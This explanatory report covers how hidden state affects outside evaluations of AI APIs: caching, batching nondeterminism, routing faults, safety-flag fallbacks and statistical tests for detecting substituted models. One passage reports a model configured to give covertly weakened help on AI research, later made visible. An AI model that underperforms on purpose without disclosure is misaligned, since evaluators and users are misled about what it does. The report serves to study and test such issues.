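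|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | One organization, within a region | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours on GPT-5.6 and later; at most 24 hours | Explicit mode with no breakpoints (GPT-5.6 and later) |
| Claude API | One workspace | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed by use | Don't request it |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google-managed Google Cloud | One organization | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed by use | Don't request it |
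| Gemini on Google Cloud | One project | At most 24 hours | A project setting |
| Gemini API for developers | Not stated for automatic caching | Not stated for automatic caching | No switch documented |

A breakpoint marks the end of the part of the prompt that the server should save. Microsoft's *prompt caching* gives 24 hours as the longest that Azure keeps this part, and as the default for models newer than GPT-5.4.

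Many benchmark questions are too short to be cached. The minimum prompt length is 1,024 tokens for recent OpenAI models, 512 for Anthropic's newest models and 4,096 for the Gemini 3 models that Google lists. Caching is more likely to affect tests of agents, because they often repeat thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions.

The most important guarantee is that people who shouldn't learn about each other's prompts don't share a cache. In a confidential test, nobody outside the evaluator's team should share the team's cache. All the services in the table that state a scope meet this requirement if the evaluator has their own organization and doesn't use a gateway in its default mode. If an evaluator compares two accounts in the same OpenAI organization, the accounts can share a cache, so the second may get faster responses because of what the first sent. OpenAI lets developers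 attach a key that separates groups of requests, but says only that it "helps prevent" users from probing each other's caches, so using two organizations is safer.

Separating the caches works better than hiding cache hits. Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could delay responses to hits until they look like misses, while still saving the computing time. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that this doesn't work on common serving software. When a hit finishes early, the requests waiting behind it start early too, so an attacker can measure the time saved by timing their own queued requests.

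An evaluator should also ask for a way to turn caching off and confirm that it is off. Google Cloud comes closest, since a customer can turn off all caching for a project and then query the setting. Anthropic's caching is off unless the developer requests it, although results from tools that run on its servers, such as web search, can enter the cache automatically. OpenAI offers no way to clear a cache manually, so an evaluator who has already run a test would have to wait up to 24 hours to start again without cached prompts. On OpenAI's older models, which have no explicit caching mode, a random string at the start of each prompt would prevent a cache match. Because the string also changes the prompt, every group in the comparison needs one.

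Finally, each response should report how many tokens came from the cache, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do. This count is usually better evidence than timing. In Fahey's direct tests, OpenAI's own counts confirmed caching that the timing test had missed. However, OpenAI counts billed reads, and it warns that the discounted price doesn't guarantee that the server reused anything. An auditor who wants to know what the server did should therefore check both the count and the timing. The provider should also state that it uses no semantic cache on the endpoint, because a count of cached prompt tokens would not necessarily reveal one.

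### How other customers' requests alter the arithmetic

Even with every cache off, an evaluator can send the same prompt twice and get two different answers. On commercial servers this often happens even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score and should give the same answer every time. The temperature setting, which most people blame, therefore doesn't fully explain the differences.

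*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces most of this nondeterminism to batching. A server groups requests from different customers and processes them together to use the hardware more efficiently. The group's size depends on how busy the server is.

Batch size can affect a model's output because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ equals 0.1, but a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ first loses the 0.1 in rounding and gets 0. Running a model involves a huge number of long sums, and the software splits them up differently for small and large batches to use the chip efficiently. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. No text passes from one customer to another,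 and the server would produce exactly the same output given exactly the same batch.

The differences are usually far too small to matter. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, the differences can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may change completely.

Thinking Machines measured how much answers to the same prompt vary at temperature zero. Its researchers asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

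Thinking Machines then replaced the parts of the software whose sums depended on batch size with versions that always add in the same order. All 1,000 answers were then identical, which is convincing evidence that those sums had caused the differences, at least for that model and set-up. The fix slows the software down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds, up from 26. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimizing the fix, so the gap could probably shrink.

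A cache hit can have a similar effect. Some software adds up the contributions of stored tokens separately from those of new ones, which changes the order of the sum. So an evaluator's earlier prompt could very occasionally change a later answer, even when the cache is working as intended.

### The noise floor for isolation tests

An evaluator who wants to know whether a heavily used account gets the same treatment as a new one cannot find out by sending both the Feynman prompt at temperature zero and checking whether the answers match. No answer to that prompt appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so even if the server treated the two accounts identically, their answers would match at most 7.8% of the time.

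The noise floor of a test is the rate at which identical treatment still produces different answers. An effect of account history is detectable only if it raises the rate of disagreement above this floor. The floor depends heavily on what the evaluator compares, and short answers vary much less than long ones. Two identical accounts will disagree about 1.6% of the time on the word after "in" in a statement of Feynman's birthplace, but they never disagreed over the first 102 tokens. Even with a floor of 1.6%, if account history raised the rate to 2.6%, an evaluator would need roughly 3,200 comparisons within one account and 3,200 between accounts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Evaluators can measure the floor only by running the same prompt repeatedly within one account and comparing the answers. Statistical tests on output text must also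 account for this noise.

Batch effects don't in themselves violate the clean-slate condition, which compares distributions of responses, not single answers. Other customers' traffic makes both distributions wider, but it can bias the comparison if it differs between the two accounts' tests. An evaluator who tests the old account on Monday morning and the new one on Sunday night may mistake an effect of the server's workload for an effect of the account. Sending a thousand prompts at once from one account and sending them slowly from the other could cause the same mistake, since the evaluator's own requests can fill the batch. Alternating between the accounts and sending requests from each at the same rate should remove most of this bias, but the added variation remains.

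A provider could reduce the variation between identical requests by running the evaluator's requests on software that always adds numbers in the same order. Any remaining difference between two accounts at temperature zero would then be much stronger evidence of hidden state. But unless the provider used the same software for everyone, the evaluator would be testing a special version of the service and would need other evidence that the public version behaves the same way.

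## Routing that depends on earlier requests or account status

Batch effects come from other customers' traffic, so they touch a new account and a heavily used one alike. Routing can depend on the customer. A provider may keep a user on the same server from one request to the next, assign an account to an experiment, or move it to a weaker model after a safety flag. Let r be the route a request takes, meaning the model, the server and the filters that handle it. If history and identity affect the answer only through the route, then

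P(y | x, s, h, a) = Σ P(r | x, s, h, a) × P(y | x, s, r), summed over all routes r

The first factor is the probability that this customer's request is sent to route r, and the second is how the model responds on that route. Unequal routing is harmless if the model responds the same way on every route. Providers aim for this when they run one model on many servers. In August 2025, some of Anthropic's routes produced worse responses than others.

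### What went wrong at Anthropic in August 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three bugs overlapped that summer:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing bug starts sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers |
| 25 August | A misconfiguration starts putting stray characters, such as Thai script, into some English answers |
| 25 or 26 August | New code for choosing tokens exposes a compiler bug, later confirmed on Haiku 3.5 |
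| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change sends many more requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic rolls back the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and rolls back the token code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic rolls back the token code for Opus 3 |
| 16 September | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud, but not yet all of Amazon Bedrock |

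The routing bug matters most for clean-slate testing. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a million-token context window (the most text a model can take in at once). Some ordinary short requests ended up on those servers and got worse answers. The postmortem does not measure how much worse the answers were or explain why these servers handled short requests badly. The model was still Sonnet 4, so a correct model name in the response would not have revealed the fault.

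An evaluator's exposure to misrouting depended heavily on the platform and the time of testing. In the worst hour on Anthropic's own platform, about one in six Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, on Google Cloud.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Even a low error rate per message can affect that many people. If the router handled each message independently at the starting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

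Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", which means that once a request had reached the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to reach the same one. Some users therefore received a single bad response, while others received many in a row. Providers probably route this way because a follow-up takes less computation on the machine that already has the conversation in its prompt cache.

Sticky routing can make an evaluator's error bars unreliable. Suppose an evaluator ran 200 agent tasks of 30 turns each during that worst hour. If each turn had been routed independently, about five turns per task would have gone to the wrong servers, and nearly every task would have had at least one such turn. If each task had stayed on its first server, about 32 tasks would have run entirely on the wrong servers and the other 168 would have been unaffected. The average share of misrouted turns is the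 same in both cases, but sticky routing gives the evaluator only 200 independent draws instead of 6,000.

Routing by account would be worse, because the whole evaluation would then have an 84% chance of being fine and a 16% chance of being bad throughout, and opening fresh sessions would not help. The word "follow-ups" in Anthropic's postmortem suggests that sticky routing applied within a conversation, but Anthropic doesn't specify there how the router recognised a returning request.

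### Why Anthropic's own evaluations missed it

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

By a rough estimate, the misrouting would have had little effect on a benchmark score. Suppose a request sent to the wrong server had a 40% chance of a correct answer instead of 80%. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, the overall score would have fallen by about 0.3 points. Even at 16%, it would have fallen by 6.4 points, roughly the spread Epoch AI found on its 198 science questions without changing the model.

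User reports were also hard to interpret. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a load-balancing change that seemed routine.

Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its "true production systems". This suggests that its earlier tests did not regularly go through the same routing as customers' requests. If so, they could not have caught a routing fault, however precise they were. Anthropic also developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions of the software, and replaced the approximate method of picking likely tokens with an exact one. The approximate method had failed only at certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the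 next time.

In the postmortem, Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Nothing in the incident contradicts this, but the statement covers only intentional reductions, and some customers still got worse answers from 5 August onwards.

### The 2026 incident and assignment to experiments

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time because of faults in the products around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, which it reversed on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a caching change with a bug, which it fixed on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it withdrew four days later. The API was unaffected, so the changes would have affected an evaluator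 testing Claude Code but not one making bare API calls.

The caching bug is an example of hidden state. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. An evaluator who paused an agent test for more than an hour would have measured worse performance than one who ran it without a break, even with the same prompts and settings.

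Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because of two unrelated changes. One was a server experiment that applied only to the company's staff. The other, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The people looking for the bug were therefore often using a version of the product in which it didn't appear.

Outside evaluators face the same difficulty whenever a provider runs an experiment on its customers. A company normally tests a change by giving it to some accounts and comparing them with the rest. It keeps each account in the same group so that the product doesn't change back and forth, which means two accounts with identical settings can get different service for weeks. In OpenAI's forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user suspected the company of testing different coding models on customers this way,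 but outsiders can't check this directly.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build, and it runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The shortening instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests, but it later lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set. Anthropic also plans more gradual rollouts, which are sensible engineering but may mean that two evaluators testing on the same day more often test different versions.

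Providers' public notices don't establish which accounts a fault has affected. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported a possible problem with one of the company's models across three API services, at first without giving a cause. OpenAI's status page shows availability figures only in aggregate and warns that individual customers' experience may differ.

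### Where a safety flag changes the service

Besides the accidental faults above, both companies deliberately change the service when a filter flags a request or an account. The table draws on OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, API pages and help pages, and on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and API documentation.

| Service | What a flag can do | How the user finds out | How long it lasts |
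|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, early 2026 | GPT-5.2 answers instead | Request logs, and a notice that OpenAI added to its products in stages | No limit stated |
| OpenAI's cyber models in the API | Requests fail | An error code | Seven days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, June 2026 | Extra checks on every request | A message in Codex | Varies, and new risky requests extend it |
| Claude Fable models in the apps | Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 answers instead | A notice, and a label on the answer | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
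| Claude Fable models in the API | A refusal, or another model's answer if the developer asked for one | Fields in the response | About an hour after a fallback, for that conversation |

A fallback model answers when the requested model's filter declines. OpenAI's early version was the hardest to notice. In February 2026, OpenAI began sending high-risk traffic from its coding product, Codex, to an older model before every version of Codex could display a notice. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes Codex becoming slower and feeling different during the day on 12 February. The user turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model. It happened again after the user verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access. This is one person's report, but the log entry is fairly clear, and an evaluator without such logs would have attributed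 GPT-5.2's answers to GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI acknowledged that these were account-level checks and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. That would be much better for evaluators, because a request-level check depends only on x, while an account-level check depends on h. A few months later, however, GPT-5.6 still had account-level checks. While users waited on such a check, Codex also offered them a retry with a faster, weaker model. Users had to choose the retry, so the switch was not hidden, but an evaluator's assistant who clicked the button would have changed the model under test.

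In the API, the effect of a flag depends on whether the developer uses safety identifiers, which are labels attached to requests to distinguish end users. According to OpenAI, a whole organisation can lose access to the model over suspicious cybersecurity activity if it doesn't use these labels. If it uses them, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Organisations with zero data retention, under which OpenAI promises not to store their prompts and outputs, also get checks that can block single requests, even partway through a streamed answer. An evaluator who chooses zero data retention to keep test questions secret is therefore testing a slightly different service.

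Anthropic's apps notify the user of every switch. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation. However, the filters check everything the model reads, including account memory, files and search results. A fact Claude saved from a toxicology chat a month earlier could contribute to a switch in a new chat about something else. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same default for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

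Anthropic's API also uses sticky routing, deliberately. It keeps a record for an hour that sends later turns of a conversation straight to the fallback model, so the customer doesn't pay for an attempt that would probably fail again. Anthropic recognises the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its opening.

Sticky routing could distort a refusal rate much as a semantic cache would. If an evaluator sends the same dangerous prompt 20 times within an hour, with fallback on, and the system treats the repeats as one conversation, Fable 5 could decline the first and never receive the other 19. The documentation does not rule this out, and it describes the matching as "best-effort", so the result might also change from run to run. Sticky routing applies only to requests with fallback on, so an evaluator can avoid it by leaving fallback off when measuring refusals.

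### How alarming prompts spoil later tests

When a provider applies controls to a whole account, a hacking test on Monday can lead it to slow, block or reroute answers to a medical advice test on Tuesday. If it does, a second evaluator who runs only the medical test will get different results, and neither evaluator will know why.

Running the harmless test before the dangerous one is better than mixing their prompts in random order. Repeating part of the harmless test afterward shows whether anything changed. Random ordering makes the comparison between the two subjects fairer by spreading the effect of a flag on the account evenly over both, but every result after the flag still describes a restricted account.

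Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as reporting that more than 95% of sessions with Fable involved no fallback. This provider-wide average is a poor guide for evaluators of dangerous capabilities, because they choose the kinds of prompts that trigger fallback.

Harmless prompts can also be routed to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 triggered a switch to a weaker model, but that the same question got a normal answer by the time of publication. Because the filter can change within days, evaluators who compare two accounts should test them at the same time.

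Providers have good reasons for these controls. As OpenAI points out, penetration testing and malware analysis use the same techniques as attacks, so a filter often can't tell a defender from an attacker from a single request. A pattern of requests is more informative, which is presumably why OpenAI looked at whole accounts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends blocking some legitimate work because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A fallback is also more useful to an ordinary customer than a refusal. None of these reasons requires the provider to hide what it has done.

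### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

For about a day, Anthropic hid one of Claude Fable 5's capability limits from users. The model came out on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, the document in which a company describes a model's testing and safeguards. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had explained in one paragraph of the card that Fable would give deliberately weakened help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. This limit would not be visible to users, unlike those on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

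The share would have been far higher for some evaluators. Safety tests often measure how well a model can do AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could make progress hard to control. An evaluator running such a test on Fable 5 could have recorded a low score and mistaken it for a lack of ability. Checking the model name would not have revealed the limit, because the answer did come from Fable 5. Comparing accounts would not have revealed it either, because the limit depended on the request and applied to everyone.

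After fierce criticism from researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding it. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and a robust safeguard takes time to build. An invisible one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives, which allowed Anthropic to release the model sooner. This argument has some merit where attackers are the concern, but Anthropic called the choice "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now lead to a visible refusal or fallback.

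### Reporting the route and separating the tests

The simplest remedy is for every response to name the model that answered and record whether a filter intervened. Anthropic's API already does most of this, but it marks a handover only on the turn where a model declines. Later turns that sticky routing sends straight to the fallback model have no marker, so counting markers undercounts fallbacks. The list of attempts in the usage record is more reliable.

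Evaluation software can collect this information automatically. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), logs the requested model and the model that answered, and counts fallbacks for each test item, including turns affected by sticky routing. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, an agent that meets a refusal typically scores zero by default, which looks the same as failing the task. Inspect can stop with an error instead.

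A published score needs the same detail. If the filter flags 40 of the 100 tasks in a hacking benchmark, and Fable 5 solves 48 of the other 60 while Opus 4.8 solves 20 of the flagged ones, the score is 68% with fallback and 48% without. Each score is correct for some customers, since the apps switch models by default and the API does not. Neither measures what Fable 5 could do on all 100 tasks, so a benchmark that lists "Claude Fable 5" should also name the fallback model and state how many tasks the fallback model answered.

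To expose the 2025 routing bug, each response would have needed a code for the server configuration and for any experiment the account was in, because the model's name alone would not have revealed it. The code could be meaningless to outsiders, since an evaluator only has to see whether it differs between two accounts or changes during a test. A provider worried about attackers probing its filters could hand over these records after the test. Without them, evaluators have to rely on statistical tests of which model is answering.

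Approved access is the other main remedy, which OpenAI offers for security work through its Daybreak programme. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, approved access through the API works only in a named project that the organisation's owner has enabled, not in the default project. For GPT-6.1 Terra, each request must also specify the approved access, or the standard safeguards apply. This design helps evaluators because it turns a hidden property of the account into a visible setting. A tester with the right approval can send the same prompts with and without the approved access and report both results.

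Approval does not guarantee an unfiltered model. OpenAI may still block, slow or reroute an approved user's request, and testers in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get the standard safeguards on the company's Astra model. At Anthropic, approved customers may get a separate model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's classifiers, and the company's *Migration guide* says that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, is restricted to approved customers. Results from Mythos are good evidence of what the underlying technology can do, but they don't show how the public version behaves.

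A separate project for dangerous prompts helps only if the provider also keeps that project's flags separate. OpenAI can restrict a whole organisation, so a hacking test in one project could still shut down another. Evaluators should ask for a written agreement that flags in the test project will not affect their other work, that the provider will report any restriction when it begins, and that a named person can lift a mistaken one. They may also want legal protection in case the provider suspends them. Because an exempt project does not behave like a customer's account, the evaluator should also run a smaller sample of the same prompts from an ordinary account, with the provider's knowledge, and publish the point at which the service changed.

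## Testing whether two accounts receive the same model

An evaluator without routing records can still test whether two accounts receive the same model by comparing their answers. If both accounts reach the same model with the same system prompt and filters, their answers to a given question come from the same distribution. A two-sample test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets of answers came from the same distribution. Researchers developed most of these tests to catch companies that advertise one model and serve another, but evaluators can also use them to compare an old account with a new one.

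### Measuring the gap between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the test that later work usually treats as the baseline. The tester sends the same prompts several times to two endpoints, then checks whether answers from the same endpoint resemble each other more than answers from different endpoints do. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

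MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

P and Q are the two endpoints' distributions of answers. E stands for an average, y and y′ are two independent answers from P, and z and z′ are two from Q. The kernel k measures how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, so "the red car" and "the blue car" score 2. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With this kernel, the MMD is also zero if the two endpoints use each token equally often at each position but combine the tokens differently.

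Suppose an evaluator asks each of two accounts three times for a colour and a fruit. The old account answers "red apple", "red apple" and "red pear". The new one answers "blue pear", "blue pear" and "red pear". Within the old account, the three possible pairs of answers have 2, 1 and 1 words in common, an average of 4/3, and the new account has the same average. Across the accounts, the nine pairs have six words in common in total, an average of 2/3. The estimated MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

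A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 4/3 is larger than chance alone would usually give. The evaluator pools the six answers and splits them into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. If the accounts receive the same model, all 20 splits are equally likely. Four of them, including the real one, give an MMD of at least 4/3, so the p-value is 4/20, or 0.2, which is weak evidence of a difference. With only three answers per account, the p-value cannot be below 2/20, or 0.1, because swapping the two groups always gives the same MMD.

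In a real test, the answers can be shuffled between the two accounts in far too many ways to try them all, so the software typically tries 500 or 1,000 random shuffles. When a test has several prompts, the tester compares and shuffles only answers to the same prompt.

### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew whether the model had been altered. They used 25 prompts that each asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, at temperature 1 and for at most 50 tokens. The altered versions either ran at lower numerical precision, which saves money, or carried a watermark. With ten answers per prompt from each version, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists, so the test would have missed a typical alteration about one time in four.

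Swapping in an entirely different model was easier to detect. The test detected every such swap except some within the Llama family, where its power fell to about 75%.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. To be fair to providers, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every endpoint from Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.

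These scores are out of date because both the models and the providers' software have changed. In the audit, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how far endpoints' coding scores diverged, so a flagged endpoint can perform just as well. Fireworks, one of two providers that disclosed anything that would alter answers, mentioned semantic caching, which could cause the test to flag an endpoint even if it runs the correct weights.

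### Ranking one answer against a reference copy

A dishonest provider might notice a customer sending the same prompt ten times, because customers rarely do this. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send each prompt to the provider only once. The tester also runs a trusted copy of the model and generates 100 answers to the same prompt. For every token in an answer, the tester uses the copy to find how high that token ranked among the likely next tokens. The answer's score is the average of these ranks on a logarithmic scale.

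The provider's answer then gets a rank r, the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower. If it scores above 73 of them, r is 0.73. When the provider serves the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from even:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

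Here n is the number of prompts, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is the value that rank would have if the ranks were evenly spaced. A large ω² means the provider's answers are too typical or too odd for the claimed model.

This design needs the model's weights and its token probabilities. It works for open models such as Llama, but an outsider can't run it on GPT or Claude.

A provider can also swap models on only some requests, which saves less money but is harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by varying the share of substituted requests from 0 to 100% and averaging each test's statistical power over that range. When the substitute was a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9B and each test used 100 calls to the provider, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models, neither test averaged more than 0.09.

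The MMD test has trouble detecting partial substitution because the MMD is a squared distance. If a provider sends a share ρ of requests to another model, the average features of its answers move only a fraction ρ of the way towards that model, so the MMD shrinks to ρ² of its value for a complete swap. At 10% substitution, 1% of the signal remains, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect it. The Anthropic routing bug that initially misdirected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests would have produced about 1/15,600 of the signal from a complete switch to the wrong servers.

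Detection is harder still because providers legitimately choose their own default temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, raised the thresholds of both tests until such choices no longer caused false alarms. Neither test then detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests. Their own test adjusts for the temperature of the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very improbable under the claimed model. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But it also needs the weights, and at that substitution rate it completely missed one close substitute, the previous release of Qwen3.8-27B served with long answers from the developer's own platform.

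*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) takes a different approach and estimates the substituted share itself from requests for random numbers.

### Recognising a model from one-word answers

When asked to choose at random, language models favor certain answers, and these differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. He put ten such requests, including ones for a letter, a city and a coin flip, to 165 models in four languages. Each model's fingerprint consists of 40 distributions of answers, one for each request in each language.

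The distance between two fingerprints is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence across the 40 distributions. For distributions p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one account always picks 42 and the other picks 42 and 47 equally often, it is about 0.31.

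To verify that an endpoint serves the claimed model, the tester collects a fingerprint from a deployment they trust and accepts the endpoint if the distance between the two fingerprints is below a threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer substitutes but rejects more genuine models. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. Bruckner measured an equal error rate of 7.3% with all 40 distributions and 10.6% with eight, which takes only about 120 one-word queries.

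A 7.3% error rate is impressive for a check that costs a few cents at most, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation. If one endpoint in 100 is fake, the tester should expect about seven false alarms among the 99 genuine ones and would usually catch the fake, so roughly eight in nine flagged endpoints would be genuine. The error rate may also be higher for the substitutions that matter most. Bruckner's trials tested false claims across every pairing of models, and most of those pairs are easier to tell apart than a model and its previous release. The trials also excluded models with reasoning that users can't turn off, which left out some flagships.

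A related method asks everyday questions such as "Name a sound" and picks which of a list of known models most likely gave the answers. With forty answers, *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. The method always picks a model from the list, so it would assign an unknown model to its nearest relative there.

### What tests of providers found in 2026

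Parikh applied the method in October 2026 to 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model. One of the other four was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick but almost certainly served Gemma 4. Its answers matched Gemma 4's, two of three replies gave its name as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts were exactly Gemma 4's. The provider replied that it served Meta's official weights but did not address the token counts. Within a week the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter. Another mismatch was probably the right model with reasoning turned off, and the remaining two are unexplained.

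Parikh also compared each endpoint with others that claimed to serve the same model. This test flagged 22 endpoints, 18 of which still matched their claimed model. An endpoint can therefore be closer to its claimed model than to any other model and still answer differently from other endpoints that claim to serve it.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on answers from official APIs and used them to test ten unnamed commercial gateways. The classifier labelled 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 as GPT-5. On the gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. For GPT-4o, it ranged from 47% to 95%. The study covers older models at one point in time, and a gateway that adds its own prompt could also lower the share. Still, an evaluator who tested "GPT-5" through the 13%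 gateway might well have published results for another model.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures how much accuracy is lost between a model's published weights and a provider's endpoint. It launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the firm runs its own copy of each model and gives every endpoint and the copy the same three tests:

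| Test | Questions or tasks | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 500 | 3 |
| Hard academic reasoning | 250 | 10 |
| Recall from long documents | 25 | 25 |

The index averages the three scores, each as a percentage of the reference copy's score, and has a 95% confidence interval. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the most restrictive endpoints for GLM-5.2 scored at most half as high as the reference copy on the reasoning test, because they cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. Some endpoints for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference copy. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched their reference copy.

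This is probably the most useful of these measurements for someone choosing a provider, but it can't confirm which model the provider is running. A different model would pass if its scores were equal, and the correct model could fail because of a short output limit. The index also covers only models whose weights Artificial Analysis can run itself.

### Comparing an evaluator's account with a new one

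To test isolation, the evaluator sends the same prompts and settings from an old account and a new one on the same endpoint, alternating between them. The new account takes the place of the reference copy, so the evaluator doesn't need the weights:

| Test | Works between two accounts on a closed model? |
|---|---|
| MMD | Yes |
| One-word answers | Yes, with repeated questions |
| Rank-based test | No, it needs token probabilities from a reference copy |
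| *API-TAIL* | No, it needs the weights |
| Benchmark scores | Yes, but they miss differences that don't affect accuracy |

Comparing two accounts is also simpler than auditing providers because two accounts on one endpoint should get the same defaults, while honest providers may have different default temperatures. The evaluator has no reason to excuse differences in defaults between the accounts, so the loss of power that *API-TAIL* found need not occur.

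Sensitivity to system prompts also becomes an advantage when a test is used to check isolation, because a prompt that only one account receives is the kind of hidden state an evaluator wants to find. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added system prompts to genuine copies of five models. The MMD test then reported a different model in 67% of cases and the rank test in 53%, which are false alarms for someone checking a provider's weights. The paper's own test compares which of several equivalent tools a model chooses. It raised an alarm in only 7% of cases, so it is better for checking weights but worse for detecting a system prompt that only one account has.

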